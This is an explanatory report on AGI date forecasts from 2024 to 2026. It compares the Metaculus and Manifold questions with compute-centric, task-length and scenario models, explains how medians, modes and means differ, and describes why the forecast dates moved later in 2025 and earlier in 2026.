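# Crowd and model forecasts of AGI dates, 2024 to 2026: how far they agree and why

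## What event does each forecast put a date on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds, unlike systems built for one job, such as playing chess. Two kinds of forecast put dates on it. A crowd forecast pools the judgement of many participants on a public website. A quantitative model calculates a date from something researchers can measure, such as the computing power used to train AI. In 2024 and 2025, both kinds mostly gave dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. But the forecasters were dating different events, some of which could happen years apart, so similar dates don't necessarily mean that they agreed.

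The term AGI does not refer to one agreed event. In September 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The choice of wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 poll of AI academics, cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. Even when the median forecast is only a few years away, a change of definition can easily double or triple the wait, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

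The crowd forecasts come from Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus is a forecasting site where participants, without betting money, assign probabilities to possible dates and the site combines their forecasts. Manifold is a prediction market where users bet play money on answers, and the price of each answer serves as the crowd's probability for it.

The models fall into three families. Compute-centric takeoff models derive dates from growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted upward for better algorithms) and account for AI speeding up its own development. Task-length extrapolations extend a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Scenario-based forecasts describe a detailed course of events over the coming years and support it with simulations. The best known is AI 2027, published in April 2025.

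### The crowd's questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier one, the Metaculus weak question. It requires a single software system with four abilities, each within easy reach of a typical college-educated person:

- It passes a Turing test, in which judges converse by text with people and machines and try to tell them apart, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
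- It solves Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

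The details of a forecasting question can matter more than the ability it is meant to test. A model trained on much of the public web probably had more than ten SAT exams in its training data, so under a strict reading of a question that sets ten as the limit, it could get full marks on the SAT and still fail to qualify.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. Its tasks need only be possible for some humans. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and is adversarial, meaning the judges ask difficult questions chosen to expose the machine. The system must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, or do an equivalent task. It needs an average of at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from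 many academic subjects, and 90% on the first attempt at interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS. A single integrated system must do all of this, rather than a bundle of specialised programs. As an example of this integration, the question says the system could report its progress aloud while it builds the car.

The Metaculus criteria have changed over time. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market that copies them, keeps an earlier version that also requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject. A March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only a 90% average on MMLU. This change makes the event slightly easier to achieve, though the model car and two-hour Turing test requirements remain.

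The strong question can resolve through a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement by the developers that an existing system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day the public first learns of the system and its capabilities, so a machine that a company finished in 2029 and described in 2030 would count as a 2030 arrival. A developer's announcement of AGI is not always enough. Brockman's remark would not resolve the question, because he did not say that Astra met these criteria.

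Manifold's main market, *AGI When?*, has a simpler event. It resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. It doesn't involve a car, an exam or a coding score, and no company has to announce anything. But the criteria are vague. They are still marked as a draft, and for details they refer traders to another Metaculus question and to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Traders have had to work out in the comments what "high quality" means. When one of them pointed to an experiment in which participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, others replied that those conversations had lasted five minutes and that the market calls for hours of expert questioning.

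A deeper objection, raised in the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, is that a judge could immediately unmask a well-behaved AGI, however intelligent, because companies train their models to be truthful and polite. Nobody has much reason to train a system to lie about being a machine. If the market's creator takes the test literally, the market's date could come well after the arrival of AI that does most mental work. But the phrase "capable of passing" allows a more generous judgement, and some traders think any real AGI could pose as a human if asked. Other Manifold markets define AGI differently. *In what year will we have AGI?*, for example, explicitly drops the robotics requirement.

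### The models' milestones

Compute-centric models, such as the Full Takeoff Model by the researcher Tom Davidson and GATE by the research group Epoch AI, forecast when AI will fully automate a set of tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, both models divide AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from performing 20% of them to performing 100%. The forecast date is when the simulated AI reaches 100%, so it doesn't depend on a judge or a demonstration.

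METR's trend tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, in half of its attempts at tasks that take people an hour. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the document behind AI 2027's dates, uses 15 minutes as the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. Forecasters often extrapolate the trend to a horizon of one month, or roughly 167 working hours.

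A month-long time horizon is measured on software tasks, and forecasters disagree widely about what an AI with that horizon could do in a real company. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon needed to replace the best engineers was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to support such forecasts, and dates a different event, the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

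AI 2027's milestone is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition includes carrying out experiments in code but not deciding which experiments are worth running. The milestone is reached when the company develops the SC internally, so the public might not hear of it until later.

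The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the AI 2027 forecasts, uses a somewhat weaker milestone called the Automated Coder (AC) and drops the thirtyfold speed requirement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the AC arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The model has three further milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the top human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. (AI 2027 used the same name for a harder milestone, with 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed.) Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at almost every kind of mental work. Its working definition is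 an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

TED-AI is the closest of these to what most people mean by AGI, and the group uses it in that sense when it charts its own AGI forecasts. But the Metaculus strong question also requires the system to assemble a model car, and remote jobs involve no such physical work. That difference could put the two dates years apart.

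| Forecast | Event | Needs robotics? | Needs a public announcement? | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus weak question | One system passes a Turing test, a Winograd test, SAT mathematics and *Montezuma's Revenge* | No | Yes | No |
| Metaculus strong question | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, builds a model car and reaches 90% on MMLU and APPS | Yes | Yes | No |
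| Manifold, *AGI When?* | An AI exists that could pass a high-quality Turing test | No | No | No |
| Compute-centric models | AI can perform 100% of the tasks in the model | No separate test | No | Implicitly: the date follows from compute and automation |
| Task-length extrapolation | Time horizon of one month on software tasks | No | No, but the trend uses released models | Implicitly: past growth continues |
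| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder, inside a company | No | No | Yes |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder, then SAR and TED-AI | No | No | Yes since mid-2026, unclear before |

The last column concerns politics more than technology. A participant on Metaculus or Manifold should give a later date if governments seem likely to restrain AI companies, because the question resolves on what actually happens. Forecasters do consider this. On the page that Longterm Wiki copied, a Chinese war over Taiwan and strong American regulation had the most votes in the list of key factors. Lifland and Jurkovic instead assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no great catastrophe and no serious supply chain disruption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the later model's documentation had implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would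 be none. They now forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Other things equal, that assumption makes the forecast date earlier.

### Median, mode and mean

Even two forecasts of the same event can give different dates if they summarize the same uncertainty differently. Suppose someone gives an AI milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2030, 20% in 2035, 15% in 2045 and 10% in 2060. The most likely year is 2027, the median is 2030 and the mean is about 2035.

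The mode, the single most likely date, is 2027. The median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The cumulative probability is 45% by 2028 and 55% by 2030, so the median is 2030. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is 2035. All three figures describe the same forecast, but they differ because the distribution is skewed. AGI cannot arrive earlier than the present, but it could arrive much later. The mean is especially sensitive to the latest dates. If the last 10% of the probability moved from 2060 to 2100, the mean would rise by four years, while the median and mode would not change.

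Real forecasts have this shape. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's weak question also showed the crowd's estimate for the strong one. The median was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and a quarter after June 2045. The later quartile was twelve years from the median, while the earlier one was less than five years away.

The headline figure on Metaculus is a median, while the large "expected" year on Manifold is a mean. A Manifold trader noticed the difference when the expected year was 2031 but the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. According to a clarification in the comments, the market counts any arrival after 2048 as 2049, which lowers the mean. With that cap, the forecaster in the example would appear as 2034 on Manifold and 2030 on Metaculus.

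### What the title "AI 2027" claimed

AI 2027 is named after roughly the year its writers considered most likely (their mode) for the arrival of the superhuman coder, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 when the scenario came out, and Eli Lifland had 2030. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the timelines forecast but not on the scenario, gave 2028, and a group of professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033.

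In January 2024, when work on the first draft of AI 2027 began, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median for AGI. He moved to 2028 shortly before publication. The team kept the earlier year in the title, partly because a rewrite would have taken a great deal of work and partly because each author still gave at least about a 20% chance to a superhuman coder by 2027. Critics replied that the authors thought the event would probably not happen by the year they had named. This is a fair criticism of the title, because the most likely year can still have a low probability, as the 30% in the example shows, and few readers would guess that a date on a cover was a mode.

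The confusion affected press coverage of the group's new model in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed their doomsday back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors. Some articles implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. Several compared the mode of the old forecast with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations, in which all the inputs vary at once. Reporters also mistook the website's default result, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

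## What dates did Metaculus and Manifold give?

The median forecast on Metaculus's strong question was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and 15 April 2030 in early December 2026. Between those months, forecasters moved it as late as November 2033 and then brought it back, mostly in the second half of 2026. Manifold's prices also shifted toward later dates during 2025, but its main market has so little trading that the headline year can jump by two or three years for no visible reason.

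### The two Metaculus dates

Both dates had already moved much closer before 2024. In 2020 the median for the strong question was about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. By mid-2023 it was October 2031. The date for the weak question was then January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. At the start of 2025 the date for the strong question was July 2031, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

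The table gives the median at each reading, with the earlier and later quartiles in brackets.

| Reading | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | | Anthony's question |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus |
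| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | | Anthony's question |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | | Anthony's question |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony's question |
| 16 November 2025 | 21 November 2027 | | Anthony's question |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
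| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The comment counts support the order of the last three rows. The strong question had 654 comments in June, 670 in the October copy and 686 in December.

The spread has changed as much as the median. In October 2025, the middle 50% of the probability on the strong question spanned almost 17 years. A year later it spanned eight and a half, mainly because the upper quartile moved from 2045 to 2036. Far fewer forecasters now give much weight to a long delay.

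For the median to return to April 2030, forecasters must also have seen evidence of faster progress than they expected in early 2025. In February 2025 they put a 25% probability on the event happening before 10 October 2026, and that day passed without it. If a forecaster had learned nothing else since then, removing that 25% and scaling up the rest would move the median to the old 62.5% point, which lay somewhere between April 2030 and April 2038, perhaps around 2033.

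Between November 2025 and June 2026 the weak question's median moved seven months later, while between January and June the strong question's date moved nine months earlier. This is strange, because the strong question describes the harder event. One likely reason is that the weak question depends on somebody running rather old tests under awkward conditions, such as the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Each month that nobody does this pushes the date back, however capable the models are. In late October 2026 forecasters still put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Some may have thought that an existing system qualified and would get the credit later, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

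### How Metaculus gets its number

According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, Metaculus scores users on their accuracy and gives some users' forecasts more weight than others. Recent forecasts also count for more than old ones. As a rule of thumb, a question with *n* forecasters needs about √*n* new predictions before the community figure moves substantially. About 1,900 people have answered the strong question, so it would need about 44 new predictions.

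A few dozen active participants can therefore shift the forecast by three years without all 1,900 people changing their minds. Some of those active participants may be new, since the strong question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and gained about 400 over the following year and a half.

The scores are meant to encourage honest forecasts and, according to The Decoder, motivate users to revisit them as new information comes in. This works well for a question about next month's inflation, because the answer comes soon and careless forecasters lose points. The strong question, however, is scheduled to stay open until December 2199, and someone who expects AGI in 2040 will wait well over a decade to find out whether the forecast earned any points. On Anthony's weak question, one type of score, the spot score, is based on forecasts as they stood on 20 January 2020, two days after the question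 opened, so nobody who joined later can earn it.

That leaves interest in the subject, which affects who takes part. 80,000 Hours suspects that the forecasters are unusually keen on AI, and notes that a good record on near-term politics and economics may not carry over to an event decades away. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on political questions) gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In January 2025 the Metaculus forecasters gave the same chance by 2027. Most of that 21-year difference may reflect when the groups were asked rather than who was in them, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and surprised nearly everyone. But Samotsvety, another group of superforecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 in a 2023 forecast.

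### Manifold's prices

In Manifold's main market, *AGI When?*, each year is a separate answer, and buying shares in a year raises that year's price. The headline year is a mean, so a change in any of these prices can move it.

In late 2024, Manifold's expected year for AGI was 2032. Early in 2025, a trader asked why it had jumped from 2027 to 2029. The expected year was 2031 on 8 April 2025 and 2034 on 18 May. On 7 March 2026, one copy of the Manifold page showed 2036 and another with the same comments showed 2038.

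Total trading in the market rose from about Ṁ970,000 in April 2025 to Ṁ980,000 in May (Ṁ stands for mana, Manifold's play money). So roughly Ṁ10,000 was traded as the date changed by three years, and Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000 free. In late 2024, a trader commented on Manifold that the market had no limit orders, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a fixed price, so one person could swing the average if nobody was around to push it back. The trader noted that 2043 was priced three times as high as 2042 or 2044, and that its price rose to 13% while they were writing the comment.

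The oddest figure is an expected year of 2046, from a copy of the Manifold page saved in May 2026. The copy lacks comments that traders posted in February, so the figure probably predates the March readings. It is very unlikely to reflect what traders believed, because the market counts no answer as later than 2049, and a mean of 2046 would require about 82% of the probability to be on that last year if the rest averaged 2032. At the end of 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI before or after 2036. If that year came from the main market's headline, The Information mistook a mean for a median.

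The small Manifold market that copies the Metaculus strong question has the opposite fault. Its expected year barely changed, from 2036.04 in April 2025 to 2036.38 in April 2026, while the Metaculus median rose by about three years over roughly the same period. The Manifold market has 23 traders, and almost none of them traded during that year.

A better guide is a series of yes-or-no markets on whether AGI will arrive before a given year, with AGI defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of prediction markets, reports that prices in early 2025 implied a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. That put the median in early 2028, about two years before the Metaculus date. The survey attributes the gap partly to Metaculus's robotics requirement. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* stood at 61%.

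A year later the prices had fallen by roughly half or more. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was down to 29% by April 2026, and its *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% in a copy from May. A rule change may explain part of the fall. In November 2025 a moderator tied the series to another Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If that market resolves no for a given year and all earlier years, the corresponding market in the series also resolves no, but a yes only leads to further discussion. The specific-year market had 40 traders, and its creator called the definition of AGI a work in progress.

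Odds on real-money betting sites moved in the same direction. *Forecasting AGI* records that early in 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi gave OpenAI a 27% and a 24% chance, respectively, of announcing AGI that year. By the end of the year, according to The Information, the two sites gave it between 11% and 15% for 2026. But OpenAI could announce AGI as a marketing move, so these odds reflect expectations about the company more than about the technology.

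Markets also have trouble with distant questions. In a 2022 discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who appears to be one of Manifold's founders said it was a classic problem that long-running markets can be inaccurate because nobody wants to lock up money for ten years. Suppose a share that pays Ṁ1 if AGI arrives after 2040 costs Ṁ0.80, and a trader is confident it is worth Ṁ0.95. Holding it for 14 years brings an expected gain of 19%, or about 1.2% a year. Almost any mispriced market on next month's news would pay better, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. The commenter mentioned loans to traders as a possible remedy.

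Traders can sell their shares before a market resolves. One Manifold user had bet everything on AGI arriving after 2025 and worried about losing it all if the answer turned out to be 2051. Another replied that they could just sell the shares in 2026. But a trader who plans to do that is forecasting what other traders will think in 2026. Manifold reports that its probabilities are on average within four percentage points of the true ones, but it can only check this on markets that have resolved, and few of those ran for decades.

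### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The strong date first moved 15 months earlier between January and February 2025. Wiblin attributes this to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that AGI, or something like it, was at most a few years away. Wiblin also mentions the publicity around AI 2027, but that scenario came out in April, after the Metaculus date had moved.

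By the end of October the strong date was more than three years later than in February, though only eight months had passed. Wiblin's main explanation is that reasoning training mostly did not transfer to messier work. Companies had trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This requires answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and coding. Many people hoped that the skill would spread further, because earlier training in following instructions had spread surprisingly widely. But the new models, though much better at mathematics, still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that the poor transfer had ruled out a plausible route to very rapid progress.

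Another reason was the computing power that longer thinking requires. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to letting them think for longer, relying largely on analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question was feasible, but ten or a hundred minutes would need more chips than the world had, so it seemed that companies could make this gain only once. More reinforcement learning did not seem an easy substitute. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, not which step went wrong. Ord estimated that such training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word.

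Older doubts also got more attention. AI models impressed people in demonstrations but changed few workplaces, and they did not improve on the job as a new employee does. Writing code is only one part of AI research, so automating it might leave the rest as a bottleneck.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was in line with the existing trend, but the public saw it as a flop. Almost a year earlier, a trader on Manifold had said that a GPT-5 without a clear leap would set back their timeline by a couple of years. The Metaculus weak date at first moved slightly earlier, from 2 May 2027 in mid-July to 19 April 2027 at the end of August. It then slipped by six months in September and October. That timing fits the mood of the autumn better than it fits the release. In the autumn, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that useful AI agents were a decade away, and a series of interviews by the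 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dwelt on what the models still lacked.

These explanations come from commentators, and nobody asked the forecasters. Metaculus lets users vote on the key factors behind a question, but the list is a poor guide to their reasoning. In October 2025, the factor with the second most votes on Anthony's weak question was a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. Wiblin wasn't sure of the explanation either. Companies have repeatedly scaled up one method until it stopped producing gains and then found another, so the limits of the latest method may be little help in predicting the next few years.

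### Why they moved earlier in 2026

Six months later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin described the first episode as perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. While he was finishing it, programmers were discovering that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial projects alone. Karpathy reversed his view within two months. There had been no visible progress on supposed obstacles such as learning on the job. The best explanation Wiblin knew was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made each step less likely to fail, until long chains of steps usually succeeded and delegating a well-defined task became faster than doing it oneself.

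Revenue was the other large surprise. Over the six months to mid-2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700%, and Anthropic was selling its models for perhaps twice what they cost to run. Revenue matters for AGI dates because it keeps investors paying for chips and research, and because businesses rarely spend tens of billions of dollars on products that aren't useful. The rent for NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 chip, had also risen by half since December, although better chips were available. Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed to about 47% quarter over quarter in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing.

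Wiblin also took back much of his argument about thinking time. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that as the tasks in METR's benchmark grew longer, the cost of having AI models complete them stayed at about 3% of what a human would charge. The models were producing chains of thought hundreds or thousands of times longer than a few years before, but mainly because people were giving them much bigger jobs, which would also have taken a human longer. In January Wiblin had warned that some agents cost about as much per hour as a software engineer, but in July he no longer expected the cost of thinking time to hold AI back much in the next few years. He cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark. But if the Metaculus forecasters shared his earlier view in late 2025, part of their move to later dates was based on a mistake.

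The evidence was mixed, as AI models were still poor at messy real-world work. An AI managing a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish officials, but it also ordered 120 eggs with no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Overall, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He now found fully automated AI research in 2028 plausible, whereas in January he would have said he could imagine it only with surprising breakthroughs.

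The timing of the Metaculus fall is harder to explain. By 20 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had been out for seven months and the revenue figures were well known, yet the strong date had moved only nine months earlier since January. It moved another 27 months earlier by the end of October and seven more by early December. Individual forecasters had reacted much sooner. FutureSearch compared the published dates of well-known forecasters and found that all those who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

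The Metaculus crowd may have been slow, since its figure changes only when people come back to revise their forecasts. Or later events may have moved it, such as the release of GPT-6 Astra and the declarations of AGI in September. By December the key factors on the Metaculus page also included a November update from the AI Futures Project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These explanations are difficult to separate because a forecaster who returns to the site because of a new model also accounts for everything they have learned since their last visit, including what happened in the winter.

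## What dates do compute-centric takeoff models give?

As published, the two best-known compute-centric models give later dates than Metaculus or Manifold. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median of 2043 for AI that could do all of humanity's cognitive work. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, has no official date, but in its simulations the world consistently gathers enough computing power within two decades to automate most tasks. Models of this kind give a date near 2030 only if the user assumes that training AGI takes much less computing power than Davidson thought, or that computing power grows faster. Since 2023, it has grown faster than he assumed.

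### How the models work

Both models begin with money. Companies spend it on chips, and on research that improves chips and algorithms. The models count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For the largest training run, Davidson uses this equation:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If all three doubled in a year, effective compute would grow eightfold.

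Research gets harder as it goes on, and both models allow for this. In the GATE paper, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, give algorithms and chips the same form of equation. With the default numbers for algorithms, it is:

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *I*^0.14 ÷ *S*^0.32

Here *S* is the efficiency of algorithms, *I* is yearly research spending and *θ* is a constant that makes the equation match today's growth. Doubling spending raises the growth rate by only about 10%, while each doubling of efficiency lowers it by about 20%. Growth also falls towards zero as algorithms approach a ceiling, which Epoch sets by default at 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency.

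The next step turns effective compute into a share of tasks. In Davidson's best guess, a training run of 10³² effective FLOP produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10³⁶ produces AI that can do all of them. GATE uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, the line works out at roughly:

share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (log *C* − 30.6) ÷ 5.9

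*C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, raised somewhat because a model can do more if it runs for longer on a task. The share stays at 10% until *C* reaches about 10³⁰·⁶, then rises along the line to 55% at the halfway point and 100% at 10³⁶·⁵.

If AI can do half of all tasks, people can move to the other half and do twice as much of it, while the work AI does soon becomes very cheap and plentiful. Davidson estimates that automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³, depending on how much the remaining human tasks limit output. For half of tasks, that is between two and eight times. He applies the same reasoning to AI research, which creates a feedback loop in which better AI directly speeds up the work on the next AI.

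GATE has no such direct route. Only Davidson's model divides AI research into tasks, although the AI Futures Project describes both models this way. GATE's tasks cover the whole economy, including physical work, and its research depends on how much is spent on it. Automation first has to make the world richer, and the extra money then pays for more chips and research. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge that this rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms while the rest of the economy barely changes.

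### Davidson's dates and what has replaced them

The most important input is the amount of compute that full automation requires. Davidson took his estimate from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Bio Anchors, which based it partly on the computation done by the human brain and by evolution. His median was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly 300 billion times the largest training run he counted in 2023. He ran 10,000 simulations, varying this and the other inputs. Because some people thought 10³⁶ was far too high, he repeated the simulations with a median of about 10³¹.

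| Chance that AI could do all cognitive tasks | Requirement centred on 10³⁶ | Requirement centred on 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 |

These dates are for what AI could do, given enough chips to run all the copies needed and up to a year of effort by businesses to fit it into their work. It might take much longer to actually replace workers. The event doesn't require robotics, so in that respect it is easier than the Metaculus strong question, but it covers every kind of cognitive work.

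Davidson was mainly interested in how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

The 2043 date is now mostly of historical interest because the growth rates assumed for it were too low. Davidson expected effective compute in the largest training run to grow about fivefold a year at first and then about 2.5-fold, before any help from AI. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, which he called conservative, and noted that a more aggressive figure would bring AGI two to five years closer. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimated doubling time of about eight months for language models, and Epoch AI put the trend in training computation at a factor of 100,000 per decade. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about ninefold a year. At that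 rate, getting from the largest run of 2023 to 10³⁶ takes around 12 years, which gives 2035 without any feedback from automation, compared with 2044 in Davidson's best-guess scenario, which included feedback.

Newer models have also largely replaced it. METR's February 2026 model gives a date of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development, a narrower milestone than automating all cognitive work. It assumes that automating a share *f* of research speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), the lowest value in Davidson's range, and that AI never quite reaches 100% automation. Like the AI Futures Model, it leaves out the wider economy, which is GATE's main subject.

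### GATE's dates

GATE's default requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, again from Bio Anchors, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ possible. The default is numerically close to Davidson's figure, but GATE measures effective FLOP relative to 2025 algorithms, while Davidson used 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became 100 times more efficient over those five years, as the trend for language models suggests, GATE's requirement is several hundred times larger than Davidson's.

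In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much the world invests in AI to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes. By default, this planner knows in advance that AI will eventually automate everything, so it invests enormous sums immediately. Potlogea and Ho report that the default run has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, a figure they call extremely unlikely to be correct. They added optional settings for investors who are unsure whether full automation is possible, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who cannot change jobs. Together, the uncertainty and research settings lower the first year's investment from 24% of world output to 15%, still far more than the world was actually spending.

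A timeline that depends on that much spending is of little use as a forecast, and Epoch AI does not offer it as one. It describes GATE's outputs as conditional on the assumptions and most useful for showing general patterns. Epoch AI came closest to publishing a date when it announced *GATE* (2025). It found that, even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. Epoch AI also notes that the model assumes every task will eventually become automatable.

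The default settings give a rough date even without the planner. At the start of 2025, the largest training run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch assumes longer thinking can make up for a training run about 300 times too small, so the run has to grow by a factor of about 200 million. If training computation follows Epoch's trend and algorithms improve by 70% a year, GATE's starting rate, this growth takes until 2036. If total growth slows to 2.5-fold a year from 2032, it takes until 2040.

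### What a requirement 1,000 times higher does to the date

At the slower of Davidson's two growth rates, 2.5-fold a year, effective compute takes seven and a half years to grow 1,000-fold. Without feedback, a compute requirement 1,000 times higher therefore delays the date by the same amount.

With feedback, the delay depends on how much AI can speed up progress. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help makes the move from 20% to 100% automation about 2.5 times faster, which here means roughly tenfold growth a year. The extra factor of 1,000 adds three years if it all falls within that period, or seven and a half if it all comes earlier, when AI is still too weak to help much.

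Davidson's own comparison with Bio Anchors, which has no feedback from automation, falls in between.

| Compute requirement | Extra compute needed to go from 20% to 100% of tasks | Bio Anchors (no feedback) | Davidson (feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 1,000 times | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10,000 times | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 1,000,000 times | 2062 | 2050 |

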